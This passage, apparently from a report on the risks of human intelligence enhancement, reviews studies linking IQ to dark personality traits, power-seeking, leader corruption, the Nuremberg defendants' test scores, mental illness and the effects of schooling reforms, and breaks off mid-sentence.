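Cognitive empathy is working out what someone feels, and affective empathy is sharing the feeling. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (2025), another meta-analysis, reports that cognitive empathy was lower in people with more psychopathic traits (*r* = -0.23) and slightly lower in more Machiavellian people (-0.09). But in *Dark Empaths and Intimate Partner Violence* (2026), people with more of the dark traits shared others' feelings less but understood them about as well as anyone else. Dolan (2025), in *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind-reading ability. One result was particularly surprising*, describes a study in which more callous adults were better at interpreting social situations. Callous people may therefore understand others well enough to exploit them, and greater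 intelligence might well improve their understanding without making them care more.

### Sadism

Newer questionnaires, including the one tested in *Short Dark Tetrad* (2026), add a fourth trait, sadism, or taking pleasure in other people's suffering. According to *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, around 7% of students report everyday, non-clinical sadism, but the true figure may be higher because people don't like to admit to it.

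In *Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?*, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) gave intelligence and personality tests to 701 people. Those with higher IQs tended to be less sadistic (*r* = -0.24) and less narcissistic (*r* = -0.20), but no less Machiavellian (*r* = -0.02). Erceg and colleagues don't know why their narcissism result differs from the meta-analyses, which deserve more weight on that trait.

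The sadism result is easier to believe, even though it comes from a single sample. According to *Psychopathy and Sadism* (2026), a systematic review, the affective and interpersonal facets of psychopathy are the best predictors of sadism. More intelligent people scored lower on the affective facet in both the 2019 meta-analysis and the London study. If the whole correlation between intelligence and sadism were causal and linear, a gain of 45 IQ points would move the average person down to about the 24th percentile for sadism.

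### Whether clever manipulators admit it

Much of this evidence, and nearly all of it for Machiavellianism and narcissism, comes from self-reports. O'Boyle and colleagues warn that respondents may disguise their manipulativeness or callousness, and that narcissists have a distorted view of themselves. *Comparative analysis of Dark Triad traits* (Denogent, Megías-Robles and colleagues, 2025) found that people higher in narcissism rated their emotional intelligence higher but scored lower on a test of it.

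Dishonest answers would matter most if intelligent manipulators were better at giving them. Suppose a questionnaire identifies 5% of people in both the more intelligent and the less intelligent half of a sample as highly manipulative, which suggests no relationship with intelligence. If half the manipulators in the more intelligent group had recognised what the questions were for and hidden the trait, and none in the other group had, the true shares would be 10% and 5%. Manipulators would have little reason to hide the trait in an anonymous survey, but a strong reason when applying to join an enhancement programme, so a questionnaire would be a poor way to screen applicants.

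The bias could also run the other way, if intelligent people are less inclined to give flattering answers. GOOD's *A new study found that smarter people tend to care less* describes research by Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates (2025). They gave 1,320 adults ability tests and a questionnaire about morality, and the more able ones rated every moral value in it as less important, including care for others. They may really have cared less, or they may have been more reluctant to agree strongly with noble statements. A few other studies also link higher ability to less desirable traits. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* (Colom and Shih Ma, 2024) reports a correlation of -0.24 between general ability and agreeableness among 299 Spanish students, and *Evil geniuses?* (Dolan, 2018) describes preliminary evidence that better reasoners are more Machiavellian. Neither outweighs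 the meta-analyses, but all of this evidence has the weakness of relying on self-report.

It is harder to deceive an interviewer than to fake answers on a questionnaire, so the London study is more valuable than its size suggests. But many other interview studies recruited prisoners, so they missed callous people clever enough to stay out of prison. O'Boyle and colleagues recommend asking people who know the participants, which would also help with this.

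None of these methods can make up for the shortage of very intelligent people. Michels's figure for Machiavellianism comes from 1,901 participants. In a random sample of that size, about 43 people would have an IQ above 130, and two or three would be above 145. The real numbers may be somewhat higher, because students often take part in such research. Michels also tested whether the relationship between psychopathy and intelligence was curved, and found that a straight line fitted about as well. But the 966 people in that raw data had an average IQ of 93. If their scores followed a bell curve, only about three were above 130, too few to reveal a bend at high intelligence.

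### What a correlation near zero implies

If intelligence has no effect on these traits, raising a group of people to an IQ of 145 would leave the proportion of callous manipulators unchanged. The small correlations for psychopathy allow a slightly more hopeful estimate. If 1% of people count as psychopaths, the correlation of -0.07 is entirely causal, and the relationship stays linear, a gain of 45 points would cut the share to a little under 0.6%. But the fall would come mostly from less impulsive and criminal behaviour. On Factor 1, where the correlation is 0.01, the share of people above the current cutoff for the top 1% would rise to about 1.1%.

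The most optimistic estimate is for the affective facet, which has a correlation of -0.16 with intelligence. If that correlation is causal, raising people's intelligence would reduce the share who are as callous as today's most callous 1% to about 0.25%. That would be a real improvement, but there is no good evidence that it would make them any less manipulative as a group.

People who remained callous after becoming more intelligent would be much more capable. Researchers have tested whether intelligence changes how dangerous psychopathic people are, mainly by looking at violence. Thomson, Kevorkian and colleagues, in *Fluid intelligence moderates the link between psychopathy and aggression*, found that reasoning ability altered the link differently in men and women. Kim, Xu and Neumann (2024), in *Assessment of Psychopathy Among Justice-Involved Adult Males With Low Versus Average Intelligence*,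 describe the evidence on whether low IQ makes psychopathic people more violent as mixed. Even a clear answer would be of limited use, because a very intelligent person who doesn't mind hurting others has better ways to get what they want than violence. IQ scores predict how well people perform at work, and they probably also predict how well people commit fraud.

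## Intelligence and the pursuit of power

The harm a clever but callous person can do depends on how much power they hold. Greater intelligence might increase that harm by making people want power more, helping them get it, or making them treat others worse once they have it.

### Wanting power

Psychologists measure several traits related to the pursuit of power. The power motive is a lasting desire to influence, impress or control other people. Researchers often assess it by asking people to write stories about ambiguous pictures and counting how often the characters do these things. Dominance is a habit of taking charge and getting one's way. Social dominance orientation is a preference for a society in which some groups rank above others, and questionnaires measure it by asking whether groups ought to be equal. A person can score high on one of these traits and low on another. For example,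 a union leader may love giving orders while campaigning for equality.

The largest studies of intelligence and leadership took ability scores from early adulthood and looked up which jobs people later held. They did not measure values, stability or the pursuit of power, so they give only indirect evidence of what people wanted.

Much of that evidence comes from the same Swedish army test scores that economists compared with charitable giving. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer) matched the scores of 1.3 million men to company records and found 26,000 chief executives among them. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched army scores to lists of everyone who ran for a municipal council or parliament between 1982 and 2010.

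Army psychologists also interviewed conscripts and gave higher leadership marks to those who were outgoing, stable, persistent and willing to take responsibility. These marks correlated at 0.34 with intelligence scores, so more intelligent young men may be somewhat keener to take charge. But the psychologists saw the test results before the interviews and may have given clever conscripts higher marks because of them. Being willing to take responsibility is also different from wanting control over other people.

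Career choices are just as hard to interpret. Adams and colleagues combined each man's test score, interview mark and height into one ranking, weighted by how well each predicted becoming a chief executive. Among men who ranked above the median chief executive of a large company, a third worked in management, compared with about 8% of Swedish men in earlier research. Ambition could explain some of that difference, but so could employers' preference for able managers. The other two thirds worked in engineering, computing, medicine, teaching and other fields. Doctors had higher intelligence scores than mayors, members of parliament or chief executives.

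Political candidates offer a better comparison, because people have some choice about whether to run, while parties and voters decide who wins. Men who ran for a municipal council and lost had scored only slightly above the average man on the army's tests. Winners had scored higher, mayors higher still, and members of parliament highest. Most of the difference between politicians and the public therefore appears after parties and voters have chosen. This isn't conclusive, because people who want power more will also try harder to rise, and some people near the bottom of a long party list may not want a seat at all. Dal Bó and colleagues cite interview-style research in which Swedish politicians mainly describe an interest in policy or in the company of people who make it, but few politicians would tell a researcher that they wanted power.

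Narcissism is another rough proxy for the pursuit of power. *Using Genes to Explore the Effects of Cognitive and Non-cognitive Skills* (Buser, Ahlskog and colleagues, 2021) describes narcissists as driven by fantasies of power and success, and narcissism has almost no correlation with intelligence. There is little sign overall that intelligence makes people hungrier for power, but these proxies are so crude that they could miss a modest effect. The most worrying result is from the coordination game in which more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred once they knew they were the more intelligent ones.

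### Obtaining power

Intelligence helps people reach positions of power, but the effect is small. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) pooled the published research in *Intelligence and leadership* and concluded that the relationship between the two was "considerably lower than previously thought". Intelligence test scores correlated at 0.17 with how effective others perceived leaders to be, which amounts to about 3% of the variation. In University of Florida News' *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004), Judge gives the example of Bill Clinton and Ronald Reagan, who led very differently but were both charismatic, partly because both were extroverts.

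Those ratings cover people who already lead, while the Swedish records show who gets elected. Mayors had scored 0.68 SD above the average man on the intelligence test and members of parliament 0.84 SD above, equivalent to IQs of about 110 and 113. Mayors had also scored 0.70 SD above average on the leadership mark. Family advantages explain only part of this, since elected politicians' lead over their own brothers was 70% as large as their lead over the population.

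The pattern is similar for chief executives. The median head of a company with assets above about $1.3 billion had scored higher than 83% of men on the intelligence test, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. He had also done better than 92% of men in the interview and was taller than 74%. In predicting which men became chief executives of any company, the interview mark had a weight of 58%, intelligence 31% and height 12%. With those weights, ten extra centimetres of height raised a man's predicted chance of becoming a chief executive about as much as nine extra IQ points.

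Adams and colleagues call this combination of traits "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the top. It clearly isn't sufficient, since more than 60,000 Swedish men had a better combination than the median head of a large company, and for every such head more than 100 equally gifted men worked lower down in management. "Necessary" is too strong for intelligence alone, because 31% of large-company heads came from the bottom three quarters of intelligence scores. The three traits account for only about a tenth of the extra pay these heads receive.

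Genetic evidence also helps, especially from fraternal twins, because chance decides which of their parents' variants each twin inherits. Buser and colleagues studied polygenic scores and careers in about 25,000 Swedish twins, including 4,797 complete fraternal pairs. People with higher genetic scores for cognitive skill had higher incomes and more prestigious jobs. When the researchers compared twins within a pair, most estimates shrank only slightly, though they became less certain. The same variants may affect several traits, so cognitive skill may not explain the whole effect.

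Income and prestige are only loosely related to power. Holding a management post is a closer measure, and its clearest genetic predictors were mental stability and willingness to take risks. About 12% of the sample had held such a post, and the figure was nearly 3 percentage points higher for people 1 SD above average on both genetic scores. Some of the cognitive scores also predicted management posts among men, but much less among women. A genetic score for narcissism predicted higher income and prestige, so not all the traits linked to success at work are ones we would want in a powerful person.

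It is possible to work out roughly what the Swedish figures imply for much more intelligent people. Suppose that the scores of members of parliament follow a bell curve with the same spread as everyone else's and a mean 0.84 SD higher. Dividing one curve by the other shows how likely a man *z* SD above average is to be a member, relative to the rate for all men:

$$R(z) = e^{0.84z - 0.84^2/2}$$

At 3 SD, or an IQ of 145, *R* is about 9. But if the spread of members' scores is slightly narrower, at 0.8 SD, the same division gives about 3. The army's test puts every IQ above 126 in a single band, so it can't show which figure is closer to the truth. Both figures also assume that intelligence causes the whole difference and that rivals do not become more intelligent too.

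Extreme intelligence may even be a handicap in some kinds of leadership. Fradera (2017) describes a study of 379 mid-level leaders, with an average IQ of 111, which found that too much intelligence can reduce a leader's effectiveness. If their scores were as spread out as the general population's, only about four had an IQ above 145, so the study provides little evidence about the range that matters for strong enhancement. Being a popular manager is also only one route to power. An enhanced group might gain power through inventions that other people need, without winning votes or approval.

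### How people behave once they have power

Leaders who abuse their power may have been corrupt before they got it, and may have sought it for that reason. To find out what power itself does, researchers have to assign it at random. Many psychologists have instead asked people to imagine or remember being powerful. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues point out in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* that participants in such studies may guess what the researcher expects and have little or nothing at stake. These weaknesses are a reason for caution about much of the older evidence that power corrupts, including claims that it makes people less attentive to others.

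In their first experiment, Bendahan and colleagues picked 162 of 478 Swiss business students at random to be leaders. Each leader made a single anonymous decision about how to divide real money with one follower or three. Half the conditions included an especially selfish fourth option.

| Leader's choice | Points with one follower (leader / follower) | Points with three followers (leader / each follower) |
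|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 / 190 | 220 / 190 |
| Equal | 210 / 210 | 210 / 210 |
| Selfish | 270 / 130 | 270 / 170 |
| Very selfish (fourth option) | 370 / 10 | 370 / 130 |

For every 5 points that a leader gained by choosing selfishly over the default, the followers together lost 6. The estimated chance of a selfish choice was 39% when the leader had one follower and three options, 61% with three followers, 59% with a fourth option, and 78% with both.

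The second experiment, with 168 leaders, tested whether people would break a rule they had endorsed. Beforehand, the experimenters asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% named the selfish division. All the leaders started with one follower and made five decisions. Then 72 of them received two more followers for the next five decisions, and a very selfish option for the last five. The rest carried on as before. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness, 47% of those with low power never made a selfish choice in the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those who had gained power.

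Bendahan and colleagues explain these results with a model in which leaders weigh money against the discomfort of breaking a social norm:

$$U = L + lx - c(p)\max(x-n,\,0)$$

Here *U* is how good the outcome is for the leader, *L* is the leader's starting sum, *x* is how far the leader goes in taking from others, and *l* is the gain from each step. The norm *n* is the furthest that other people consider justified, and *c*(*p*) is the discomfort of each step beyond it. By assumption, *c* gets smaller as the leader's power, *p*, grows. Once *c* falls below *l*, the leader does best by taking as much as possible.

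But leaders could have behaved this way without any change in their consciences. A selfish choice takes 60 points from a single follower but only 20 from each of three, so it may seem less harmful, as Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge. The very selfish option also gives the leader 150 extra points instead of 50. Someone who would break a rule for 100 points but not for 50 will look honest until that option appears. The timing fits this explanation fairly well. The estimated probability that a leader would choose selfishly in all five decisions rose from 20% to 25% when leaders gained followers, which could be due to chance. It then rose to 39% when they gained the very selfish option.

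Even if power only revealed what these leaders were already willing to do, it would still be hard to choose trustworthy people in advance. Students who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire behaved less selfishly at the start, but their honesty didn't reduce the effect of gaining power. The effect was larger in leaders with more testosterone. Mead et al. (2018) suggest that narcissism may explain this link, if power gives these high-testosterone leaders a stronger sense of entitlement.

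Once the analysis included personality, hormones and the other measures, intelligence predicted neither how selfish leaders were at first nor how much more selfish they became. In the raw data, the more intelligent leaders were slightly more selfish at the start (*r* = 0.17), but men in this sample scored higher on the test and were also more selfish. Adjusting for sex alone reduces the correlation to about 0.08. Bendahan and colleagues did not test whether power affects more intelligent leaders differently, which would be the most useful thing to know about enhanced people. They mentioned that countries with higher average intelligence have less corruption, but such countries may also be richer and have better courts.

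### The Nuremberg defendants

Before the trial of leading Nazis at Nuremberg, American prison staff gave 21 of the defendants an intelligence test. The Vintage News (2016) reports that they used a German adaptation of the Wechsler-Bellevue, one of the most widely used tests of the time. The average score was 128. Twelve defendants scored at least 128, a level that only about 2.2% of the population reached. The scores below come from lists published by History Room (2021) and Famous Trials.

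| Defendant | Position | IQ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hjalmar Schacht | Economics minister and central banker | 143 | Acquitted |
| Arthur Seyss-Inquart | Ruler of the occupied Netherlands | 141 | Death |
| Hermann Göring | Head of the air force | 138 | Death |
| Karl Dönitz | Head of the navy | 138 | 10 years |
| Albert Speer | Armaments minister | 128 | 20 years |
| Rudolf Hess | Hitler's deputy | 120 | Life |
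| Ernst Kaltenbrunner | Head of the main security office | 113 | Death |
| Julius Streicher | Publisher of an antisemitic newspaper | 106 | Death |

The other thirteen scored between 118 and 134.

These scores are less exact than they look. The Paris Review notes that the prison psychiatrist, Douglas Kelley, needed a translator to give psychological tests, and that the psychologist, Gustave Gilbert, had little experience with diagnostic testing. Because IQ scores are relative to age, Schacht, who was 68, may not have answered more questions correctly than Göring, who was 52. Still, errors of several points would not change the overall pattern.

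Seyss-Inquart and Göring are much better examples of intelligent war criminals than Schacht, whom the tribunal acquitted. Seyss-Inquart governed the Netherlands while the Nazis deported most of its Jews to their deaths, and Göring authorised the planning of the "final solution" in 1941. Both scored more than 2.5 SD above the mean. These two men are enough to refute the belief that anyone that clever will see that mass murder is wrong, or will see it and therefore refuse to take part.

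The scores cannot show whether intelligent people are more or less likely than others to commit atrocities, because the Nuremberg staff tested only men whom the Allies had already chosen to prosecute. About a million German adults must have been as intelligent as the average defendant. Some of them ran camps, some hid Jews and most did neither. Working out a rate would require scores from across the population, both for people who took part in atrocities and for people who didn't.

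The high average also doesn't show that the Nazi movement especially attracted intelligent people. The defendants had run ministries, armies and an occupied country, and people who reach such positions tend to be more intelligent than average even in a peaceful democracy like Sweden. A fairer comparison would be with Allied ministers and commanders, but Gilbert and Kelley had no reason to test them.

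## Intelligence and mental illness

Even if enhanced people had decent motives and no great wish for power, the plan could still fail if many of them became seriously mentally ill. The belief that genius and madness go together is at least as old as Aristotle. Two large modern studies of people in roughly the top 2% of intelligence reached opposite conclusions about it, most likely because they selected participants differently.

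### The Mensa survey

Karpinski, Kinase Kolb and colleagues (2018), in *High intelligence*, emailed a questionnaire to members of American Mensa. The 3,715 people in the final sample were 53 years old on average. They reported which disorders a professional had diagnosed and which they only suspected. The study had no comparison group of people with ordinary IQs, so Karpinski and colleagues used published national rates instead.

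| Condition | National rate | Mensa, diagnosed | Mensa, diagnosed or suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood disorders | 9.5% | 26.8% | 36.6% |
| Anxiety disorders | 10.9% | 20.0% | 37.3% |
| Attention deficit disorders | 4.1% | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| Autism spectrum disorders | 1.0% | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Environmental allergies | 10.6% | 33.2% | 45.9% |

Karpinski and colleagues explain these figures with a "hyper brain/hyper body" theory. They propose that very intelligent people react more intensely to their surroundings and worry and brood more, and that the constant stress then upsets their immune systems. But the analysis didn't measure worry or stress, so it can't show whether this happens.

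The comparison with national rates is also unreliable. Those rates don't include people's own suspicions, so the last column has no national equivalent. The national figure for depression counts people who had an episode within a year, whereas a Mensa member might well have reported a diagnosis from decades earlier. The survey's most dramatic result is that Asperger's syndrome, diagnosed or suspected, was 223 times as common in Mensa as in the country. That ratio comes from dividing a figure made up mostly of members' suspicions by a national rate of 0.026%.

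A bigger problem is who joins Mensa. It had about 55,000 American members, roughly 1% of the five million or so American adults who would qualify. Williams and colleagues pointed out a bias in who gets tested. People who feel out of place may also be keener to join a society for people like themselves, and people with health problems may be keener to answer a survey about health.

A modest amount of selection at each step could produce the survey's results. Suppose that very intelligent people have mood disorders at the national rate of 9.5%, but that those with a disorder are 1.5 times as likely as the others to take a test, 1.5 times as likely to join once they qualify, and 1.5 times as likely to answer the questionnaire. They are then 3.4 times as likely to end up in the sample, and 26% of the sample will have a mood disorder, almost exactly what the survey found. Nobody has measured these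 ratios, so this doesn't prove that selection explains the whole result, but it easily could.

### The UK Biobank comparison

Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by studying people who had volunteered for a general medical study and taken its cognitive tests. They compared 16,137 people who scored more than 2 SD above the British mean with 236,273 who scored within 2 SD of it.

The high scorers were less likely to have anxiety (odds ratio 0.69) or post-traumatic stress disorder (0.67). If 10% of the average group had an anxiety disorder, an odds ratio of 0.69 would mean that about 7% of the high scorers did. The high scorers were also slightly less neurotic, by 0.12 SD, and less likely to feel isolated. The two groups did not differ significantly in depression or the other psychiatric disorders.

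The high scorers had been through less trauma, so their lower rate of post-traumatic stress may have little to do with resilience. Their odds of having been abused as children, for example, were 38% lower. Abuse may hold back a child's intelligence, in which case raising an adult's intelligence would not undo the trauma.

The two studies partly agree on allergies. The high scorers in Biobank had 13% higher odds of having an allergy, mainly eczema and allergies to things such as food, but they did not have more asthma or hay fever. Williams and colleagues suggest that intelligent people may be more likely to live in cities, where allergies are more common, or may be quicker to notice symptoms and see a doctor.

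Williams and colleagues argue that the unusually good health of Biobank's volunteers shouldn't affect the comparison, because the study defined each disorder the same way for both groups. That is right only if illness keeps intelligent and less intelligent people from volunteering equally. If people with both low ability and poor mental health are the least likely to volunteer, the average group will look too healthy, and the high scorers' true advantage will be larger than the study found.

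The sample also contained very few people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder or eating disorders, and the statistical models for these conditions did not fit properly. So the study provides good evidence about anxiety but little evidence about psychosis, which is the greater worry for a project that depends on its members' judgement.

### Whole populations

Karpinski and colleagues suggested checking their result in other groups with reliable test scores, such as the military. They also criticized earlier research for relying on hospital records, which miss milder illness, and for often leaving out the very intelligent. A Norwegian study addresses all of these points fairly well. In *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders*, Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues (2025) matched the army test scores of 272,351 men born in the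 1970s to the diagnoses that primary care doctors recorded when the men were 36 to 40. About 96% of Norwegian-born men in these cohorts attended the army's selection procedure.

The army grouped scores into nine bands, each 7.5 IQ points wide except at the ends. In the lowest band, 30% of men received a psychiatric diagnosis during those five years. The share fell with each higher band, to 10% in the highest, which covers about the top 4% of men. No disorder clearly became more common at the top.

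The pattern is especially strong for schizophrenia, where each step up in band lowered the odds by 21%, compared with 13% for depression and 6% for bipolar disorder and mania.

Nordmo and colleagues also compared brothers, adjusting for education. Being one band higher was then associated with 10% lower odds of any disorder, compared with 16% lower in the whole population, so family background and schooling explain some of the link but not most of it. If the rest is causal and the pattern continues, a gain of 45 IQ points would reduce the share of men with a diagnosis from 19% to about 11%.

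That estimate is probably too optimistic. Some of the men may already have been unwell at 18, which would have lowered their scores, and intelligent men may be less inclined to see a doctor. The estimate also excludes any psychiatric harm from the method of enhancement, such as the psychosis that stimulants can cause.

The general pattern has a few exceptions. *School achievement in adolescence and the risk of mental disorders*, which covers 1,070,880 people born in Finland between 1980 and 2000, reports that pupils with better grades had a lower risk of every kind of disorder except eating disorders, for which their risk was higher. Grades reflect diligence as well as intelligence, and driven, self-critical pupils may be more likely both to get high marks and to develop anorexia.

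The evidence on alcohol is less consistent. Hatch, Jones and colleagues (2007), in *Childhood cognitive ability and adult mental health*, studied 1,875 Britons born in 1946. Women with higher childhood ability reported fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression at 53, but both men and women with higher childhood ability were more likely to show signs of alcohol abuse as adults on a screening questionnaire. In Norway, the more intelligent men were much less likely to be diagnosed with chronic alcohol abuse. Differences between the two countries and generations may explain this. But intelligent drinkers may also be better at keeping their jobs and avoiding doctors, in which case medical records make intelligent people look healthier than they are.

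### Bipolar disorder

People with bipolar disorder have episodes of mania and usually of depression too. Mania can bring great energy, little sleep and complete confidence in reckless plans, so it would be dangerous in someone with a lot of responsibility. If any mental illness is more common among very able people, it is probably bipolar disorder.

The strongest evidence of a link between high intelligence and bipolar disorder comes from a Swedish study of school grades. *Excellent school performance at age 16 and risk of adult bipolar disorder* (MacCabe, Lambe and colleagues, 2010) followed about 714,000 people who had finished compulsory school between 1988 and 1997. By an average age of 26, 280 of them had been admitted to hospital with bipolar disorder. The rate was about 13 in 10,000 among pupils whose grades were more than two standard deviations above the mean (12 of 9,427) and 3.5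 in 10,000 among those with average grades (160 of 461,628). After allowing for length of follow-up, the top pupils' risk was 3.8 times that of pupils with average grades, and it was 3.3 times after adjusting for parents' education, social class and other background factors. Pupils with the worst grades had about twice the risk of those with average grades.

At the average rate, the top group would have had about three cases, so the result depends on nine extra people. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but there are other possible ones. Pupils in the early stages of mania might have studied with unusual energy. When MacCabe and colleagues left out everyone who fell ill within three years of the exams, the ratio dropped to 1.35, although this removed nearly a third of the cases and made the estimate very imprecise. Psychiatrists who think of bipolar disorder as an illness of clever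 people may also diagnose it more readily in clever patients. That could help to explain why the top pupils had less schizophrenia than average and more bipolar disorder.

The Swedish army's intelligence tests measure ability better than grades do. In *Is bipolar disorder more common in highly intelligent people?* (2013), Gale, Batty and colleagues followed 1,049,607 conscripts for an average of 23 years. Hospitals admitted 3,174 of them (30 in 10,000) with bipolar disorder, and the risk fell steadily as intelligence rose.

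The result changed when Gale and colleagues looked only at "pure" bipolar disorder, meaning cases with no other psychiatric diagnosis other than depression or another mood disorder. About a third of cases were pure. The risk of pure bipolar disorder was highest in the least intelligent men but also somewhat raised in the most intelligent. On the strictest definition, which allowed no other diagnosis and covered 817 men, the top intelligence band had a 24% higher risk than men of average intelligence, or about two extra cases per 10,000 men. The increase was 60% for men with high scores on the verbal test.

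Even this small increase may not mean that intelligence causes bipolar disorder. More intelligent men have fewer other psychiatric disorders, so those who develop bipolar disorder are more likely to have it alone. If 30 in 10,000 men developed bipolar disorder at every level of intelligence, and 30% of cases were pure among average men but 40% among the most intelligent, then pure bipolar disorder would be a third more common among the most intelligent (12 in 10,000 against 9), even though intelligence had no effect on the risk of bipolar disorder. The risk of any form of bipolar disorder is more useful for deciding whether enhancement is safe, and in this study that risk was lower among more intelligent men.

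Smaller studies have reported a link too. The Dunedin study, which has followed about a thousand people born in New Zealand in the early 1970s, found that children with higher IQs were more likely to develop mania as adults. As Gale and colleagues note, only eight people developed it, a little under 1%, which is too few to rely on. In a British cohort, children with higher IQs at 8 reported more manic features at 22 or 23. The University of Glasgow's *Scientists discover link between childhood IQ and bipolar disorder* warns that this correlation may not be causal. Manic features, such as unusual energy or racing thoughts, are also much more common than bipolar disorder.

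Finnish records suggest the opposite. *School performance and later diagnoses of nonaffective psychoses, bipolar disorder, and depression* (Gyllenberg, Ristikari and colleagues, 2022) followed 50,508 people born in 1987 until they were 28. The table shows the share who received each diagnosis from a specialist.

| Average grade at 15–16 | Schizophrenia and similar psychoses | Bipolar disorder | Depression |
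|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1.5 SD below the mean | 2.7% | 1.2% | 9.0% |
| Within 0.5 SD of the mean | 1.4% | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| At least 1.5 SD above the mean | 1.0% | 0.9% | 5.6% |

The top Finnish group is broader than the top Swedish one, so the effect should be weaker there. Even so, a rough calculation suggests that if the Swedish pattern held in Finland, the top group would have had about twice the average rate of bipolar disorder. Its actual rate was slightly below average. The Finnish data include outpatients, so it may be that only the severe cases that put young people in hospital are more common among the best pupils.

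Family studies give little support to the idea that high intelligence and bipolar disorder share a cause. Children of a bipolar parent have about a 9% chance of developing the disorder, compared with 1% in the general population. If the same genes produced both high intelligence and bipolar disorder, these children should be more intelligent than average. *Intellectual Functioning in Offspring of Parents with Bipolar Disorder* (Klimes-Dougan, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 16 studies that measured the children's overall IQ. Twelve found no significant difference from other children, and three found lower scores. However, most of the studies included only 20 to 50 children of bipolar parents, and genetic correlations test the idea more directly.

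Intelligence seems to protect people from bipolar disorder less than from other illnesses, and perhaps not at all. It is still unclear whether very high intelligence raises the risk, which matters for planning. If the ratio of 3.8 from the Swedish schools applied to the lifetime risk of 1%, about four people in a project with 100 very able people would develop the disorder. Using the conscripts' figure of 24% instead, the estimate would be about one.

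### Follow-ups of gifted children

*Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* (Tourreix, Besançon and Gonthier, 2023), a systematic review of 240 articles, found no good evidence that gifted children are more anxious than others. In one of the larger studies, 584 children with IQs of at least 130 were less anxious than 4,923 other children. Five of the six studies of depression covered by an earlier review found no difference between gifted children and others. Gifted children were about as perfectionist as others overall, and tended to set themselves high standards without being more afraid of mistakes. Many parents and teachers still believe that gifted children are fragile. The review cites a survey of a French Facebook group about giftedness in which 96% of the adults thought gifted children were more anxious than others.

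Tourreix and colleagues left out studies of gifted children who also had a condition such as autism or attention deficit disorder. This makes sense for studying the effects of giftedness alone, but it means the review can't show how often giftedness and these conditions occur together.

Childhood is also too early to judge the risk of psychosis or bipolar disorder, which usually begin later. The psychologist Lewis Terman began the best-known long-term study in 1921, with about 1,500 Californian children, most of whom had IQs of at least 135. As adults, they had about as much serious mental illness as other Americans, or slightly less. But Terman found many of them by asking teachers to name their brightest pupils, and teachers probably overlooked some clever children who were troubled or disruptive. This is the reverse of the bias in the Mensa survey.

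The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the 1970s, relied more on test scores, giving college entrance exams to children of about 12. Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow reported in 2020 that its members, including 220 people from the top 0.01% in ability (an IQ of roughly 155 or more), had above-average psychological well-being at 50. This is encouraging, but a well-being questionnaire doesn't diagnose mental illness, and people who became seriously ill may have stopped answering.

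### How far up the range the data reach

Most of the large studies put everyone above a fairly modest score into one group. The top band starts at an IQ of about 126 in the Norwegian army data and at a similar score in the Swedish data. The Biobank comparison starts at 130, but if its high scores are distributed as they are in the general population, only about 1,000 of its 16,137 high scorers were above 145. If 1% of those people had bipolar disorder, that would be about ten cases.

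A sharp rise in mental illness at very high intelligence could easily go unnoticed in such groups. Only about 3% of the men in Norway's top band would have had an IQ above 145. If their risk of a psychiatric diagnosis were double that of the other men in the band, the rate for the whole band would rise from 10% to about 10.3%. Tourreix and colleagues found very few studies of children with IQs above 145. Strong enhancement would raise an average person's IQ to about 145, and a person with an IQ of 130 would reach between 160 and 180. Nobody has studied enough people in that range to count cases of psychosis.

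## Schooling, lead and other causes that raise a population's intelligence

Most of the evidence so far compares people who already differ in intelligence. But governments have also raised the intelligence of whole populations, usually for other reasons, by keeping children in school longer and taking lead out of petrol. If higher intelligence changes people's values or stability, some of the change should appear afterwards in court records, election rolls and personality tests. However, the average gains in intelligence were small, and each policy also changed a lot besides intelligence.

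### What a year of school adds

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated in a meta-analysis, *How much does education improve intelligence?*, that an extra year of school adds 1 to 5 IQ points. The range is wide because it covers three kinds of study.

| Who the researchers compared | IQ points per extra year | Average age at the final test |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar early test scores but different amounts of later education | 1.2 | 63 |
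| People schooled before and after a change in the law | 2.1 | 48 |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 | 10 |

The middle figure, from changes in the law, is probably the best guide. In the first kind of study, the early tests contain errors, so people with equal scores weren't always equally able. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* questions whether higher education raises intelligence at all. Studies of school-entry dates give the largest gains, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found none that checked whether those gains last into adulthood. Gains from changes in the law seem to last, since they were at least as large in people tested at 71 as in people tested at 18.

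It is less clear what people gain from schooling. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* points out that school can improve scores by teaching relevant knowledge, better strategies and skill at taking tests. Most of the studies used separate tests of particular abilities, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't tell whether general intelligence had risen. They also knew of no study that tested whether the IQ points people gain from school later improve their lives.

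### The Norwegian reform

Before Norway lengthened compulsory schooling, a 14-year-old could leave school, take a practical course that usually lasted a year, or go to an academic middle school, which in rural areas might be too far to travel to each day. Afterwards, every municipality had to teach all its pupils for two more years.

*Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores* (Brinch and Galloway, 2012) estimated that each extra year of schooling added 3.7 IQ points. It compared the change in scores in municipalities that adopted the reform in a given year with the change in those that didn't. The reform raised average IQ by 0.603 points but average schooling by only 0.163 years, because many boys would have stayed on anyway. Dividing the first number by the second gives the 3.7 points. When Brinch and Galloway pretended that the reform had happened two years earlier or later, they found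 no significant effect, which suggests that scores weren't already changing at different rates in different municipalities.

The division is valid only if the reform raised scores solely by keeping boys in school longer. Brinch and Galloway accept that this may not be true, because the reform also standardised what the middle schools taught.

Using a school reform to learn what intelligence does to values requires a second division:

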